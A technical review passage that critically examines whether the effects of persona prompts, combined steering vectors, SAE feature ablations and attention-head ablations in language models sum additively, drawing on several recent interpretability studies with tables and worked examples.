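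The smaller experiment crossed four personas (Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks (commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book), for 12 cells. Xu ran it on Gemma-2-2B and on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. The larger experiment crossed eight personas with six tasks, for 48 cells. Its personas had long descriptions, such as a primary-care physician with 25 years' practice. Xu did not run this one on the larger Qwen model.

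The main test was a substitution. While the model processed the full prompt, Xu replaced the activation at one layer and one token position with the predicted sum, $h_0 + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, where $h_0$ is the activation for the "neither" prompt. Xu then compared the model's predictions over the next ten tokens with those of the undisturbed model. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Xu uses 0.1 as a rough mark for a substitution that leaves the output essentially intact. These are the medians at the last token of the prompt, with the layer in brackets:

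| Model | Cells | Early layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.0004 (6) | 0.033 (10) | 0.371 (14) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48 | 0.072 (10) | 0.229 (14) | 0.518 (18) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 12 | 0.022 (7) | 0.026 (11) | 0.065 (15) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 48 | 0.030 (7) | 0.112 (15) | 0.198 (20) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 12 | 0.031 (9) | 0.030 (14) | 0.074 (20) |

Summing the two effects is accurate in the early layers and less accurate in later ones. In Gemma's 12-cell experiment, the median error reached 1.371 by layer 18. The sum stayed accurate into later layers at the first two tokens of the answer, where the median errors at layer 14 were 0.049 and 0.060, compared with 0.371 at the last prompt token. Long persona descriptions made the errors larger but didn't change the pattern.

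The activations add less well than these figures suggest. At layer 14 of Gemma, in the larger experiment, the joint effect and the predicted sum had a median cosine of 0.82 at the last prompt token. The persona and task effects had a cosine of only 0.17, so this agreement isn't just due to all the vectors being nearly parallel. But at a cosine of 0.82, the component of the joint effect perpendicular to the sum is $\sqrt{1-0.82^2} \approx 0.57$ times as long as the joint effect, so the interaction vector must be at least that long. Exact addition is therefore a badly wrong description of how the model stores a persona and a task together at that layer.

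Xu acknowledges that the interaction can be large even where the substitution does little harm. One possible explanation is that the next layer rescales the activation before using it, which would remove some of the error. However, rescaling can only remove a difference in the activation's overall length, and Xu did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation for the good results in early layers is that the substitution changes only one token position, so attention in later layers can still retrieve the persona and the task from the rest of the prompt. If the last token's activation carries little information about either at layer 6, replacing it with almost any similar activation will leave the output intact. Substituting the "neither" activation $h_0$, or the task-only activation, at the same position would test this. If that also gave a divergence of 0.0004, the figure would not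 be evidence of addition. Xu does not report this control. The rise in error with depth doesn't rule out this explanation, because it would also occur if the activation at that position simply became more important in later layers.

### A behavioural check that could hardly fail

Xu also checked whether the substitution preserved the persona in longer answers. Before running the experiment, Xu listed words typical of each persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer and "symptoms" for a doctor. Gemma then generated 80-token answers for 24 combinations of persona and task, and Xu counted the answers that contained at least one word from the persona's list.

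| Condition | Answers with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Predicted sum substituted at layer 14 | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Persona vector subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Persona text missing from the prompt | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The third row undermines Xu's reading of the second row as confirmation that the sum carries the persona. If the persona reaches the answer through this activation, subtracting the persona vector should remove it, but the persona's words appeared slightly more often after subtraction than with the sum. The first three rows differ by one answer each, which is well within chance. Xu explains the subtraction result by noting that the model can still attend to the persona's description in the prompt. That is surely right, but it applies equally to the second row. Almost any vector put in that one place would probably have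 scored about 60%.

To rule this out, Xu ran a further experiment that replaced the persona in the prompt with "a thoughtful person", kept the task, and substituted activations in that prompt. The median divergence from the true persona answer was 3.05 with no substitution, 2.84 with the predicted sum and 2.64 with the exact activation copied from the full prompt. Substituting the sum at three to nine layers at once gave between 2.81 and 3.04.

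Even the exact activation barely helped, so this failure isn't evidence against additivity. It means that a persona acts on the answer through many token positions and that no single activation can replace it. Comparing the sum with the exact activation is still informative, because here the model had no persona text to use instead. The sum reduced the divergence by 0.21 and the exact activation reduced it by 0.41, so the sum recovered about half of the exact activation's effect. This ratio is rough because the effects are so small, but it is much lower than the ratio of 58% to 67%.

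### Personality vectors that add

The clearest success comes from steering. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each vector is a difference of means between answers written under instructions to show a trait and answers written under instructions to suppress it. Another language model scores the steered text from 0 to 100. In a separate exercise, ratings from language-model judges correlated at 0.91 with those of three human experts.

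One of their experiments is a complete 2×2 design. It adds a vector for being inventive and a vector for being nervous, both at dose 1, and scores the text for those two traits and for carelessness. The bottom row shows $I$, calculated from their scores.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
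| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction term | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

In another experiment with the same judge, the 95% confidence intervals were mostly between ±1 and ±1.6 points per score. If the scores here are about as precise, the noise floor for the interaction term is two or three points, and all three values are well below it. The vectors also have large effects on their target traits, 25 and 33 points, so the small interactions are not due to weak vectors.

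This is a fairly easy case, however, because the inventive and nervous vectors hardly affect each other's traits. Feng and colleagues chose the pair because the vectors are approximately perpendicular. The first two columns therefore test only whether each vector keeps its effect when the other is present. Carelessness is the only trait to which both vectors contribute, and one contributes just 0.7 points while the other contributes 7.7.

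In a second experiment, they held an outgoing vector at dose 1 and varied the dose of a compassionate vector. They take the results as evidence that the traits are independent, because extraversion moved by no more than 1.2 points while agreeableness responded. But independence also requires the compassionate vector to have the same effect on agreeableness with or without the outgoing vector, and this looks less clear when the results are compared with their single-vector results. At the layer they normally use, the scores were as follows.

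| Dose of the compassionate vector | Change in score, alone | Change in score, with the outgoing vector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −19.0 | −5.7 |
| +1 | +5.1 | +5.2 |
| +2 | +6.3 | +7.4 |

At positive doses the effects add. At a dose of −1 the interaction term is 13.3 points, far more than noise could plausibly produce. The ceiling of the scale can't explain it, because both series start at about 91 and move down. Perhaps an outgoing manner makes text seem warm even when the model is steered toward coldness. However, the two series come from separate experiments, and if the judge scored answers to different questions in each, that could explain some of the interaction.

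Feng and colleagues also gave the steered model a 44-item personality questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting a solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector did alone. These results are useful for designing a personality, but they test whether each trait rises or falls, not whether the sizes of the changes sum.

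The same goes for scaling, where the questionnaire scores had correlations above 0.9 with dose for most traits. Over four doses, a response can curve strongly and still correlate highly with dose. For example, the judge's scores for nervousness at doses of −1, 0, 1 and 2 were 6.6, 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8. Their correlation with dose is 0.95, although the increases from one dose to the next are about 6, 33 and 51 points.

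### Traits that affect each other

Other studies of personality steering seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B along one Big Five trait at a time and had a judge score all five traits from 1 to 5. They subtracted the scores under negative steering from those under positive steering, so the largest possible difference was 4. On Llama, the openness vector changed neuroticism (−3.5 points) more than it changed openness (3.1 points).

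They then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular to one another and repeated the experiment. The openness vector now changed openness by 2.9 and neuroticism by −3.0. Across the traits, the largest unintended effect was often about as big as the intended one, whether or not the vectors had been made perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors also made the text less fluent. For extraversion, the fluency scores under positive and negative steering fell from 4.9 and 4.3 to as low as 3.8 and 3.6.

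None of this counts against additivity, because Bhandari and colleagues never added two vectors at once. They measured spillover, the effect of one vector on another trait, which is different from an interaction between vectors. In the experiment with inventive and nervous vectors, the nervous vector changed carelessness by 7.7 points, and the two vectors' effects on carelessness still summed exactly. A researcher who knows the spillover can include it in the prediction.

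Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't remove the spillover, because the spillover depends on a different dot product. Let $o$ and $n$ be the vectors for openness and neuroticism, and let $g_n$ be the slope of the neuroticism score with respect to the activation. For a small dose, steering with $o$ changes the neuroticism score by $g_n^\top o$. The adjustment makes $n^\top o$ zero, but $g_n$ and $n$ are different vectors, just as the vector that reads a feature can differ from the one that stores it. A zero dot product also doesn't make the interaction term vanish, since that term depends on the curvature of the response. The adjusted vectors also kept 83–94% of the original signal, by Bhandari and colleagues' measure, so a large change in behaviour was not very likely.

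*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports the same gap between geometry and behaviour in three families of models, where removing the overlap between trait vectors made a negligible difference to the text. It also reports that Big Five vectors are nearly perpendicular before any overlap is removed. That is hard to reconcile with *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which gives a cosine of 0.68 between openness and extraversion, or with Feng and colleagues, whose vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75. The overlap evidently depends a good deal on how researchers extract the vectors, and knowing it is no substitute for measuring whether the effects sum.

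### Several styles at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined vectors in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, with poor results. They extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis, sarcasm and a formal tone, from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first chose a layer and dose for each vector, using the dose that expressed the style most strongly while a judge still rated the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then applied two vectors at once, in several ways.

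| Method | Change in style score, Qwen / Llama | Coherence, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector at a different layer | −26.6 / −18.9 | 40.5 / 47.7 |
| Sum, after removing the overlap | −28.5 / −15.7 | 36.8 / 56.0 |
| Mean of the two vectors at their tuned doses | −29.9 / −19.9 | 47.9 / 65.0 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 / −25.7 | 97.0 / 94.5 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 / −22.7 | 75.9 / 87.6 |

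The change is relative to each vector's score when used alone, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every method lost at least 15 points. Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors for writing emails and summaries. Style scores fell with each addition, and with four vectors most methods no longer expressed the requested styles at all.

The last three rows of the table are weak evidence against additivity because these methods reduce the dose. Taking the mean of two vectors halves each one, so even if the response were perfectly linear, each style would lose half its effect, or three quarters with four vectors. The unit-length methods reduce the dose even more. Their overall dose is twice the length of an average steering vector, so with two vectors each contributes about one average length, whereas the individual tuning had searched doses from about 1 to 5. The reduced dose also explains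 the odd rise in coherence under these methods as more styles were added. The mean of $n$ perpendicular unit vectors has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the total push falls from 0.71 of the dose with two vectors to 0.50 with four.

The first row is more serious because it keeps both doses at full strength. Even so, we can't compute an interaction term. Additivity predicts that adding the second vector will change the first style's score by as much as the second vector changes it on its own, and Subbiah and colleagues do not report that number. The effects still very probably fail to sum at these doses. The second vector's own effect could in principle account for a drop of 27 points, but this is hard to believe for styles such as rhyme and screenplay format. Ordinary answers seldom contain these styles, so their scores without either vector are already near zero and have almost no room to fall.

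The coherence scores suggest that the judge didn't find much rhyme or sarcasm because the text had become incoherent. Tuning had already made each vector about as strong as it could be while keeping the text coherent, and the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either. With both applied, coherence on Qwen fell to 40.5, far below the minimum of 75 set for each vector alone.

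*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why summing vectors works badly. The vectors can differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 in the paper's example, so the longest one dominates the sum. They can also partly cancel, as those for a concise and an expert tone do (cosine −0.45), or reinforce each other, as those for casual and empathetic do (0.46). These problems make it hard to get several traits in equal measure, and the paper introduces a method that rotates activations instead. But additivity predicts all three problems. For example, if one vector has three times the effect of another, their sum should mostly resemble the first.

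### Mixing two film directors

In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) chose two vectors that ought to conflict. One came from passages associated with Steven Spielberg's films, which they describe as hopeful, and the other from passages associated with Martin Scorsese's, which they describe as morally dark. They steered a 14-billion-parameter model with weighted sums of the two unit-length vectors, keeping the total weight at one. The model then wrote scenes about a moral choice.

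At a dose of 1, the moral tone was darkest when Scorsese's share was a quarter (−0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1) and about neutral with Scorsese alone, although one would expect the scenes to darken steadily as his share grew. A classifier trained to tell the two directors apart gave Spielberg a probability near 100% up to an even mixture, 97% at three quarters Scorsese and 49% for pure Scorsese. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the Spielberg direction suppresses the Scorsese direction.

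This design is closer to the averaging check than to a 2×2 design, because raising one vector's share lowers the other's and no condition has both vectors at full dose. If the response were linear, the tone of every mixture would lie on a straight line between the two pure cases, so a dip at one quarter would fail the check. The dip is uncertain, though, because for pure Spielberg, one standard deviation either side of the mean covered −1.0 to +0.25.

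Sahoo and Shenk also report no scores for unsteered text. A classifier that can't recognise Scorsese even when his vector is added alone may label most of the model's prose as Spielberg, which would explain the mixtures' high scores without any suppression. The dose is another problem, because they added the vectors at 19 layers at once. When they used only layer 28, the Spielberg vector shifted the tone by +0.47 and the Scorsese vector by −0.50, roughly as expected. At a dose of 1.5 across all 19 layers, the tone score was close to zero for every mixture, probably because the text was too garbled for the classifier. Mixing also weakens the intervention, since the equal mixture has only 0.80 of the length of either vector. Sahoo and Shenk use this to explain why mixtures gave more fluent text than either director's vector alone.

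### Extracting the joint direction itself

All the steering experiments so far combine vectors that were extracted separately. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted a direction for the combination itself. They used eight personality functions from Carl Jung's typology, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition, only as labels, since the typology has little scientific support. A model answered a questionnaire as each of more than 2,100 fictional characters. For a single function, the direction was the difference of means between the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring characters. For a pair of functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and extracted a new direction in the same way.

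They then asked how closely a weighted sum of the two single directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ could match the joint direction $u_{12}$. They chose the weights that minimise the length of the residual,

$$r = u_{12} - w_1u_1 - w_2u_2 .$$

The joint direction has length 1, so a residual of 0 is a perfect match and a residual of 1 is no match at all. These are the averages over twelve pairs:

| What the two single directions had to match | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
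|---|---|---|---|
| Their own joint direction | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| An unrelated joint direction | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| A random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison with unrelated directions matters most, because any two personality vectors from one model have something in common. Without this comparison, a residual of 0.38 would look more impressive than it is. Zai and colleagues call the remaining residual substantial, but $0.38^2$ is only about 0.14, so the two single directions account for roughly 86% of the squared length of a joint direction with that residual.

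Simple additivity also requires equal weights, but here the weights were free to differ. For introverted thinking with extroverted intuition, the best weights were 0.93 and 0.25 on Llama, and 1.09 and 0.11 on Gemma. For half the pairs on Gemma, the joint direction was nearly the same as one of its parts.

The experiment has no noise floor, and the measured residual could be too large or too small. Some of it must be sampling error, because a mean over ten characters is imprecise. Extracting the same joint direction again from different characters would show how much. Overlap between the sets of characters could make the residual too small. A character who scores very high on one function will often rank high on the sum, and using the same character to define both the single-function and joint directions makes them more alike, regardless of how the model represents the functions. Zai and colleagues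 did not steer with the fitted sum, so it is unknown whether the missing 14% matters for behaviour. They did steer Llama with one of the joint directions, and this shifted both of its functions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement goes away once one looks at what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Dose in the combination | Readout | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
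| Xu | Full text of both | Activations and next-token predictions | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, inventive and nervous | Same as alone, moderate | Judge's score | Yes |
| Bhandari and colleagues | One vector at a time | Judge's score | No |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Full but near the limit, or reduced | Judge's score | No |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Shares that sum to one | Trained classifiers | No |

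The most useful comparison is between Feng and colleagues and Subbiah and colleagues, because both added two vectors to a Qwen model of the same size and used judges on the same scale. Dose is the most likely reason their results differ. Feng and colleagues' nervous vector brought nervousness to 45.6 at dose 1, less than half of what it reached at dose 2, so neither the model nor the scale was near its limit. Subbiah and colleagues used doses close to the point where the text loses coherence. The styles they combined may also conflict in the text itself, since a short answer has few sentences in which to be both a screenplay and a tweet. Running their pairs at half the tuned doses, with all four conditions, would separate these explanations, because most of the interaction should disappear if dose is the cause.

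Even a complete 2×2 design tests only one strength of each vector, and its result depends on what counts as "neither". Xu's stock persona is a thoughtful person, which may suit some tasks better than others. Replacing it with a bored person would change two of the four prompts and could change the interaction. The steering version avoids this problem because "neither" means adding nothing, but it can't show that the model stores two traits additively. Showing that would require running both versions on the same pair of traits, which none of these experiments did.

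The number of conditions also grows quickly with the number of vectors. Checking every pair of five vectors at one dose takes 16 conditions, and checking every combination takes 32. Even if every pair adds, three vectors together may not, because the third can make the model's text stop making sense. Feng and colleagues built a system that adjusts up to five traits during a conversation by summing their vectors. Judges preferred its answers to the unsteered model's in 73–91% of comparisons, so it is useful whether or not the effects add.

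## Do the effects of removed features and attention heads sum?

Researchers base most claims about features and circuits on ablation, which removes part of a model's activations, whereas steering adds to them. The additivity check has the same form for both. However, a failed check means something different for SAE features at one layer than for attention heads in different layers, because the heads feed into one another and the features don't.

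### Removing subsets of SAE features

SAE features add by construction within an activation, but their effects on the output may not. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala tested this on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and removed different subsets of them. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features reproduces the original activation exactly. They measured logits or logit differences on six simple tasks, such as recalling a fact or making a verb agree with its subject.

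Let $g(S)$ be the readout when the model keeps only the features in $S$. An additive model gives each feature a fixed weight:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i .$$

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in $g$ that the best additive model fails to explain,

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[(g(S) - a(S))^2\right]}{\text{Var}_S\left[g(S)\right]},$$

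with every subset equally likely. Zero means exact additivity, and 1 means that the additive model does no better than always guessing the average. There are 65,536 subsets of 16 features, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted the weights on 256 and measured the error on the other 128.

They also prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions. If $\bar I_{ij}$ is the interaction term for features $i$ and $j$, averaged over which other features are present, then pairs contribute

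$$\frac{1}{16\,\text{Var}_S[g(S)]}\sum_{i<j} \bar I_{ij}^{\,2}$$

to the residual, and the remainder comes from groups of three or more.

### A small residual can hide a large interaction

The SAR is easy to misread. Take two features with the following readouts.

| Features kept | Readout | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 1.25 |
| B only | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 |

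The separate effects predict 2 for both features together, but the true value is 3, so the interaction term is 1, half the predicted effect. Yet the variance of the four readouts is 1.1875 and the mean squared error of the fit is 0.0625, so the SAR is only 0.05, and one could truthfully report that an additive model explains 95% of the variation.

This happens because the fit gives each feature a weight of 1.5 instead of using its separate effect. That weight is halfway between the feature's effect alone (1) and its effect when the other feature is present (2), so it absorbs most of the interaction. With more features, the gap can be much wider. If each of 16 features raises the readout by 1 on its own and each of the 120 pairs adds another 0.2, all 16 together give 40, while the separate effects sum to 16. The SAR in this example is 0.012.

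A low SAR therefore supports fitting weights to many combinations, but it does not guarantee that adding up effects measured one feature at a time will be accurate. SAR also squares the interactions, which discards their sign. For example, two features that can each produce the full effect alone (readouts 0, 1, 1, 1) and two that produce it only together (0, 0, 0, 1) both have a SAR of one third.

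The sign of the interaction term depends on the starting point. In the table, when both features are present at the start, removing either one alone causes a drop of 2, and removing both causes a drop of 3. The interaction term is therefore −1 for the removals, although it was +1 for the additions.

### How additive the features were

The median SAR ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and task. It was also positive in all 57 settings that Ma and colleagues tried, which include other models and layers. A positive value was expected, because a squared error can't be negative and nobody expected the later layers to be exactly linear. Noise contributes a negligible amount to these values, since the estimate was below $10^{-12}$ with a readout that is linear by construction.

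The 18 medians come from fairly late layers, where little computation remains to create interactions. For fact recall in Mistral, the SAR was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. It fell with depth in eight of nine such comparisons. Halving the amount removed also lowered the SAR in eight of nine cases, as expected if curvature is the cause.

To test whether any way of splitting the activation would do as well, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same total. The SAE features had a lower median SAR in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and almost zero for comparing numbers in the same model (0.0646 against 0.0656).

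This is a good control, but if one or two features dominate the activation, the SAE would beat the random mixtures whatever its features represent. Each feature is either kept or removed, and two points always lie on a line, so curvature along one feature's direction never counts against additivity. A random mixture spreads a large feature over many pieces, and the same curvature then shows up as interactions between the pieces. Repeating the comparison on prompts where the 16 contributions are about equally large would help to show whether this affected the result.

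Additive models worked well for choosing between combinations on these tasks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on unseen subsets averaged 0.978, and adding a term for every pair raised it to 0.996. The same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms did worse than the pair terms in all 18 cases, so the improvement wasn't just due to extra flexibility.

Steering was much harder to predict. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 combinations of them. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained and ranked unseen combinations with a correlation of 0.587. Adding pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.779. For single subjects, pairwise terms improved the correlation for chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71 but made predictions worse for economics,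 engineering, law and mathematics, probably because a model with 137 coefficients overfits a noisy score based on 100 questions.

Like probability, accuracy is a poor scale for this check, because effects on accuracy may not add even when the effects on the logits add perfectly. Rerunning the analysis on the logit of the correct answer would show how much of the 64% comes from converting logits to accuracy.

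Among six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong, while the SAR correlated with it (0.27 to 0.43). Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the effects of an SAE's features add, so additivity has to be measured separately.

### When another head takes over

Attention heads can fail the check by much more, as the two redundant heads in the email example did. In the extreme case, head B writes the right answer only if head A has not. The readout is then 2 with both heads, 2 with either one and 0 with neither, so removing either head alone leaves the readout unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 2.

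Measuring the intact model more carefully doesn't help. Let $q$ be 1 if A is present and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the activity of head B, normally 1. The readout is

$$R = 2\left[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\right].$$

With $q = 1$, the slope of $R$ with respect to $b$ is $2(1-q) = 0$. Head B is active, but its gradient and the effect of removing it are both zero. The same is true of an active head that has nothing to do with the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses this construction to prove that no score based on such measurements of the intact model can always distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one.

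Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Three heads, the name movers, copy "Anna" to the output, and the readout is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". When researchers removed the name movers, the model still mostly got the answer right because other heads contributed more to the correct answer.

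In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same thing with whole attention layers. When they removed one layer, another compensated. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so encourages redundancy.

Part of the explanation is that some heads stop suppressing the answer, which requires no backup. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's logit when the word has appeared in the text and earlier parts of the model already predict it. If the name movers stop predicting "Anna", such a head no longer lowers that word's logit. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed.

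The effect also occurs on ordinary training text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the head's own contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed.

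They also traced some of it to the step before the logits, where the model divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the divisor shrinks, which amplifies everything that remains. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only indicative.

### Measuring the hand-off

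Gong and colleagues give the most detailed account of backups in the name task. They compared separate and joint removal of the three name movers and the eight heads that earlier work had labelled backups. With no heads removed, the readout was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

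A random set of the same size was roughly additive. Effects were also roughly additive within the name movers and within the backups, but not between the two groups. Removing the groups separately caused losses of 0.28 and 0.30, while removing both caused a loss of 1.30, which gives an interaction term of 0.72. A researcher who tested only the name movers would have concluded that their effects add and that they account for about a tenth of the behaviour.

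To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues remove every other head in turn, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grew. With one removed head A and one candidate B, the growth in B's cost is

$$\left(C_{AB} - C_A\right) - C_B ,$$

where $C$ is the cost of removing the heads in the subscript. This is the interaction term. With three removed heads, the change in the candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with any one, two or three of them, and it still takes only two runs per candidate. (Their ranking score uses the size of the change in the whole output distribution, not the gap between the two names.) For 141 candidates this comes to 283 runs per prompt set, a matter of seconds on GPT-2 Small.

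Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best standard attribution method, which scores each head's importance in the intact model, did so 66.5% of the time. Scoring heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracks that of the name movers gave 93%, so the backups can also be found without removing the name movers. When three other heads were removed instead, matched to the name movers for the damage caused, the figure for their method fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the model is disturbed.

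Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and froze the eight labelled backups at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The readout fell by a further 0.57. This is better evidence than the ranking because it shows that the model's performance depends on the backups' response.

But heads that nobody had labelled as backups made up at least as much of the loss as the labelled backups did. Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11, and that of all the remaining heads from −0.77 to 0.39, an increase of 1.16. McDougall and colleagues' suppressing heads are the obvious candidates for this second increase.

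The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Across four groups of heads with different roles, the method's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair. On eight other models, removing the heads it chose did more damage than removing random heads in every case, but a gradient-based method that uses only the intact model did slightly better on average.

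### Backups or counterweights?

The word "backup" suggests a head that waits and then switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through no signal (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). They then measured how much each of 81 downstream parts contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

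$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

A part with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows. It already opposes the core in the intact model, and its contribution rises when the core is weakened. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts, and negative for 52 of those. The lines also explained 65–91% of the variation at intermediate doses that were not used in the fit. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

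If a backup head switched on at some threshold, the effect of removing it would stay flat and then rise as the name movers were turned down. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their data show no sign of a switch. When they turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the average effect of removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Averaging over eight heads and many prompts could, however, smooth out individual thresholds.

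It is more doubtful that one mechanism explains everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. With each removal, backup heads contributed more and suppressing heads suppressed less. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to these downstream heads also weakened the suppression, but it barely changed the backup heads. The backup heads must therefore be responding through some other route, so a rule about the direct link between two parts won't explain their response.

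The dispute matters for the additivity check because a part that cancels some of another part's output breaks additivity even in a linear network. Suppose head A adds 2 to the readout and a later part B reads A's output and cancels 70% of it, so the intact readout is 0.6. Removing A lowers the readout by 0.6, since B then has nothing to cancel. Removing B raises it by 1.4. Removing both lowers it by 0.6, but the separate effects sum to an increase of 0.8.

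In a linear network, the effects of steering vectors sum, but the effects of ablations may not. Steering adds a fixed vector, whereas ablation sets a part's output to a fixed value, so the change depends on what the output would otherwise have been. If removing A already brings B's output to that value, removing B as well has no further effect.

### An interaction means little without a causal graph

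So a non-zero interaction term is evidence against a causal claim only if the claim includes how the parts are connected. Each of four simple arrangements gives a different pattern.

| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B passes on A's signal | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B takes over when A is gone | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
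| B cancels 70% of A's signal | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | +1.4 |

An interaction term of +2 refutes the claim that two heads contribute independently. The claim that one head backs up the other predicts a positive interaction, so +2 is consistent with it and zero would refute it. A positive interaction alone doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, but the effects of removing each head separately do, because removing a counterweight from the intact model improves the readout. If a paper doesn't specify a graph beforehand, any of these results can be explained afterwards.

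*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on the name task, for which earlier work had proposed a graph. In that graph, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice and pass the information to other heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to "Tom". All 36 pairs of one head from each group had negative interaction terms, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected if the heads form a chain.

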